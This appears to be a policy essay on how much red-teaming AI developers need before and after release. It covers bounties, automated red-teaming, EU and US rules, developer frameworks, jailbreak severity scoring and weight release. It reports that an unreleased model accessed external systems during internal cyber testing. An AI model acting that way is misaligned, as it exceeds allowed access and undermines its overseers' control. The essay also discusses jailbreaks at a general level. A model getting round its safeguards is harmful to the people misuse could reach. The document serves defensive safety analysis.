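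Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* supports using a mix of testers. In the company's experience, public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle flaws that take deep technical knowledge to spot. But no developer has published the figures needed to fill in a table like this for a real model.

Automated testing could change the best split of red-teaming effort. Anthropic (2026) compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran on its biological safeguards between April and September. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission on 23 and matched it on the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

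A developer with such a system should probably run it first and then pay people to look for what it misses. The first $100,000 of a bounty might then be worth much less than 30 points. But Anthropic's comparison used questions it had already chosen for the bounty, so the result doesn't show that the system could replace someone who notices a harm those questions don't cover.

### What governments and developers require now

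The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to naming an amount of testing. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks, and to test more thoroughly the more their case for release depends on those safeguards. They must also give evaluation teams enough time, and the code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods.

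The 20 days are calendar time, so the effort depends on the size of the team. One person working eight hours a day would put in 160 hours, and fifty people would put in 8,000. If one person found no failures in 160 hours, the upper bound on the rate of discovery would be about one failure every 53 hours. Some of the 20 days must go to designing the tests and analysing the results, which leaves less time for attacks.

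The code also requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it, which may be more demanding. That standard rises as attackers improve, but the developer decides which attackers are relevant. The code requires outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one that has already proved acceptably safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Finally, it requires a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that somebody gets around the safeguards, but doesn't specify its size.

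In the United States, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

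BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, explains that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. They were negotiating calendar time, and the number of days doesn't determine how many people would test a model or what they would try. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) points out that the order contains no specifics on safety testing.

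When the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with access to the safeguards. It will also assign technical staff to work with the government's evaluators and provide computing power for their tests, but it hasn't committed to a number of days, testers or hours.

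If a model could help novices make biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that the developer present a "strong argument" that the model's safeguards are hard to circumvent reliably. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ideally judge the arguments.

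The policy also sets a relative target for internal red teaming, which should become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all participants in Anthropic's bounties combined. Anthropic believes its automated system has achieved this. With a relative target, a developer doesn't have to choose an arbitrary number of hours, but it could also meet the target by running a bounty that attracts few good hunters.

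In its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI promises to confirm internally and show externally that safeguards are "sufficient". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for not explaining how much assurance would be enough. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit with Californian law and the EU code, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

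None of these rules and promises sets a minimum number of hours, attempts or dollars for red teaming. The only figures they include are for calendar time, and a deadline that is too tight can make testing worse. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline and found that the extra time had improved them (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

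### The case for moving effort after release

Before release, a developer can't reproduce the number and variety of people who will attack a public model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may do better to spend some of its effort finding and fixing failures quickly after release.

Suppose attackers find a serious new jailbreak once a month, and the developer takes ten days to notice and repair each one. The model is open to misuse for 120 days a year. Cutting the delay to two days would reduce this to 24 days. Making jailbreaks five times as rare would have the same effect, but if the rate of discovery is inversely proportional to total testing, as in the software theory, that would take about five times as much total testing.

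Anthropic has followed this approach for some time. Its 2024 plans included monitoring conversations for new jailbreaks and quickly retraining classifiers to block them. In May 2025, it warned that the effectiveness of its safeguards "may shift dynamically" and listed a bounty and rapid response among its continuing protections. After the Fable 5 episode, it opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and promised that a team would monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It will start deploying defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

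The EU code also lists bounties as one way to monitor a model after release. It requires developers to give enough outside evaluators free access to a model, unless it is similar to one that has already proved acceptably safe. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Monitoring can also reveal problems that attacks on the safeguards would miss. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Red teamers could have spent any number of hours attacking those classifiers without discovering that some conversations never went through them.

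### Deciding which jailbreaks to repair first

A developer that relies on repairs has to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
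- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated 0. Otherwise, the combined score is a minimum that the developer can raise but not lower. The developer might raise it, for example, if there is no quick way to fix the flaw.

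Records of testers' effort help developers score a jailbreak's discoverability. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. A developer that knows a tester found a jailbreak in six hours can judge that attackers may soon find it too.

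The confidentiality score looks too high. Keeping a jailbreak secret doesn't stop someone else from finding it, as the duplicate reports to Linux's maintainers show.

Better tools can change the rating in either direction. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have given attackers a new capability. The same jailbreak would be rated 0 today, because every scanner can detect the flaw. But as attackers' tools improve, a jailbreak that once took months to find may take only a few days, which would raise its discoverability score. Developers should therefore rescore any jailbreak they have not fixed.

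CNAS proposes a similar measure, diffusion, which is how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. It also rates depth, which is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also on long tasks the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although limited depth was an important limit on AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks and rate their severity. This would avoid leaving the rating to the developer, which has an interest in a low one.

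### When testing has to come first

Fast repairs can't undo harm that has already happened. If a model gives someone the missing step for making a biological weapon, the developer can't take back the answer, even if it blocks later requests. Under the EU code, developers should consider whether a risk could materialise faster than they can respond and whether the damage would be permanent. Repairs also depend on somebody noticing the problem, and a person planning an attack has no reason to report a working jailbreak.

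The case for testing before release is even stronger when a developer lets people download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer can't update or recall the copies, and users can run them without any classifiers. A red team would have to find out what the model can do without classifiers, because blocking attacks on the developer's own website would prove very little about the downloaded copies. The EU code suggests keeping the weights private at first as one possible precaution.

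Some failures can cause damage before release. eWeek reports that in August 2026, OpenAI tightened its internal controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. To catch failures like this, the developer needs to test the model before giving it access to tools and networks, which may be long before the public launch.

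But if a single failure would be catastrophic, more testing alone can't make a release safe, because testers would need many times as many hours as attackers will spend, and they can't put in that many. The developer can reduce the hours attackers get, for example by limiting early access to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This also gives the developer time to learn from real use before more people get access.

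How much testing a model needs before release depends heavily on whether the developer could undo the harm it causes. A short test and good monitoring may be enough for a hosted model whose worst likely failure is writing malware that ordinary scanners already catch. But if a downloadable model could help someone cause a pandemic, even the most red teaming the developer can afford may not be enough to justify releasing it.
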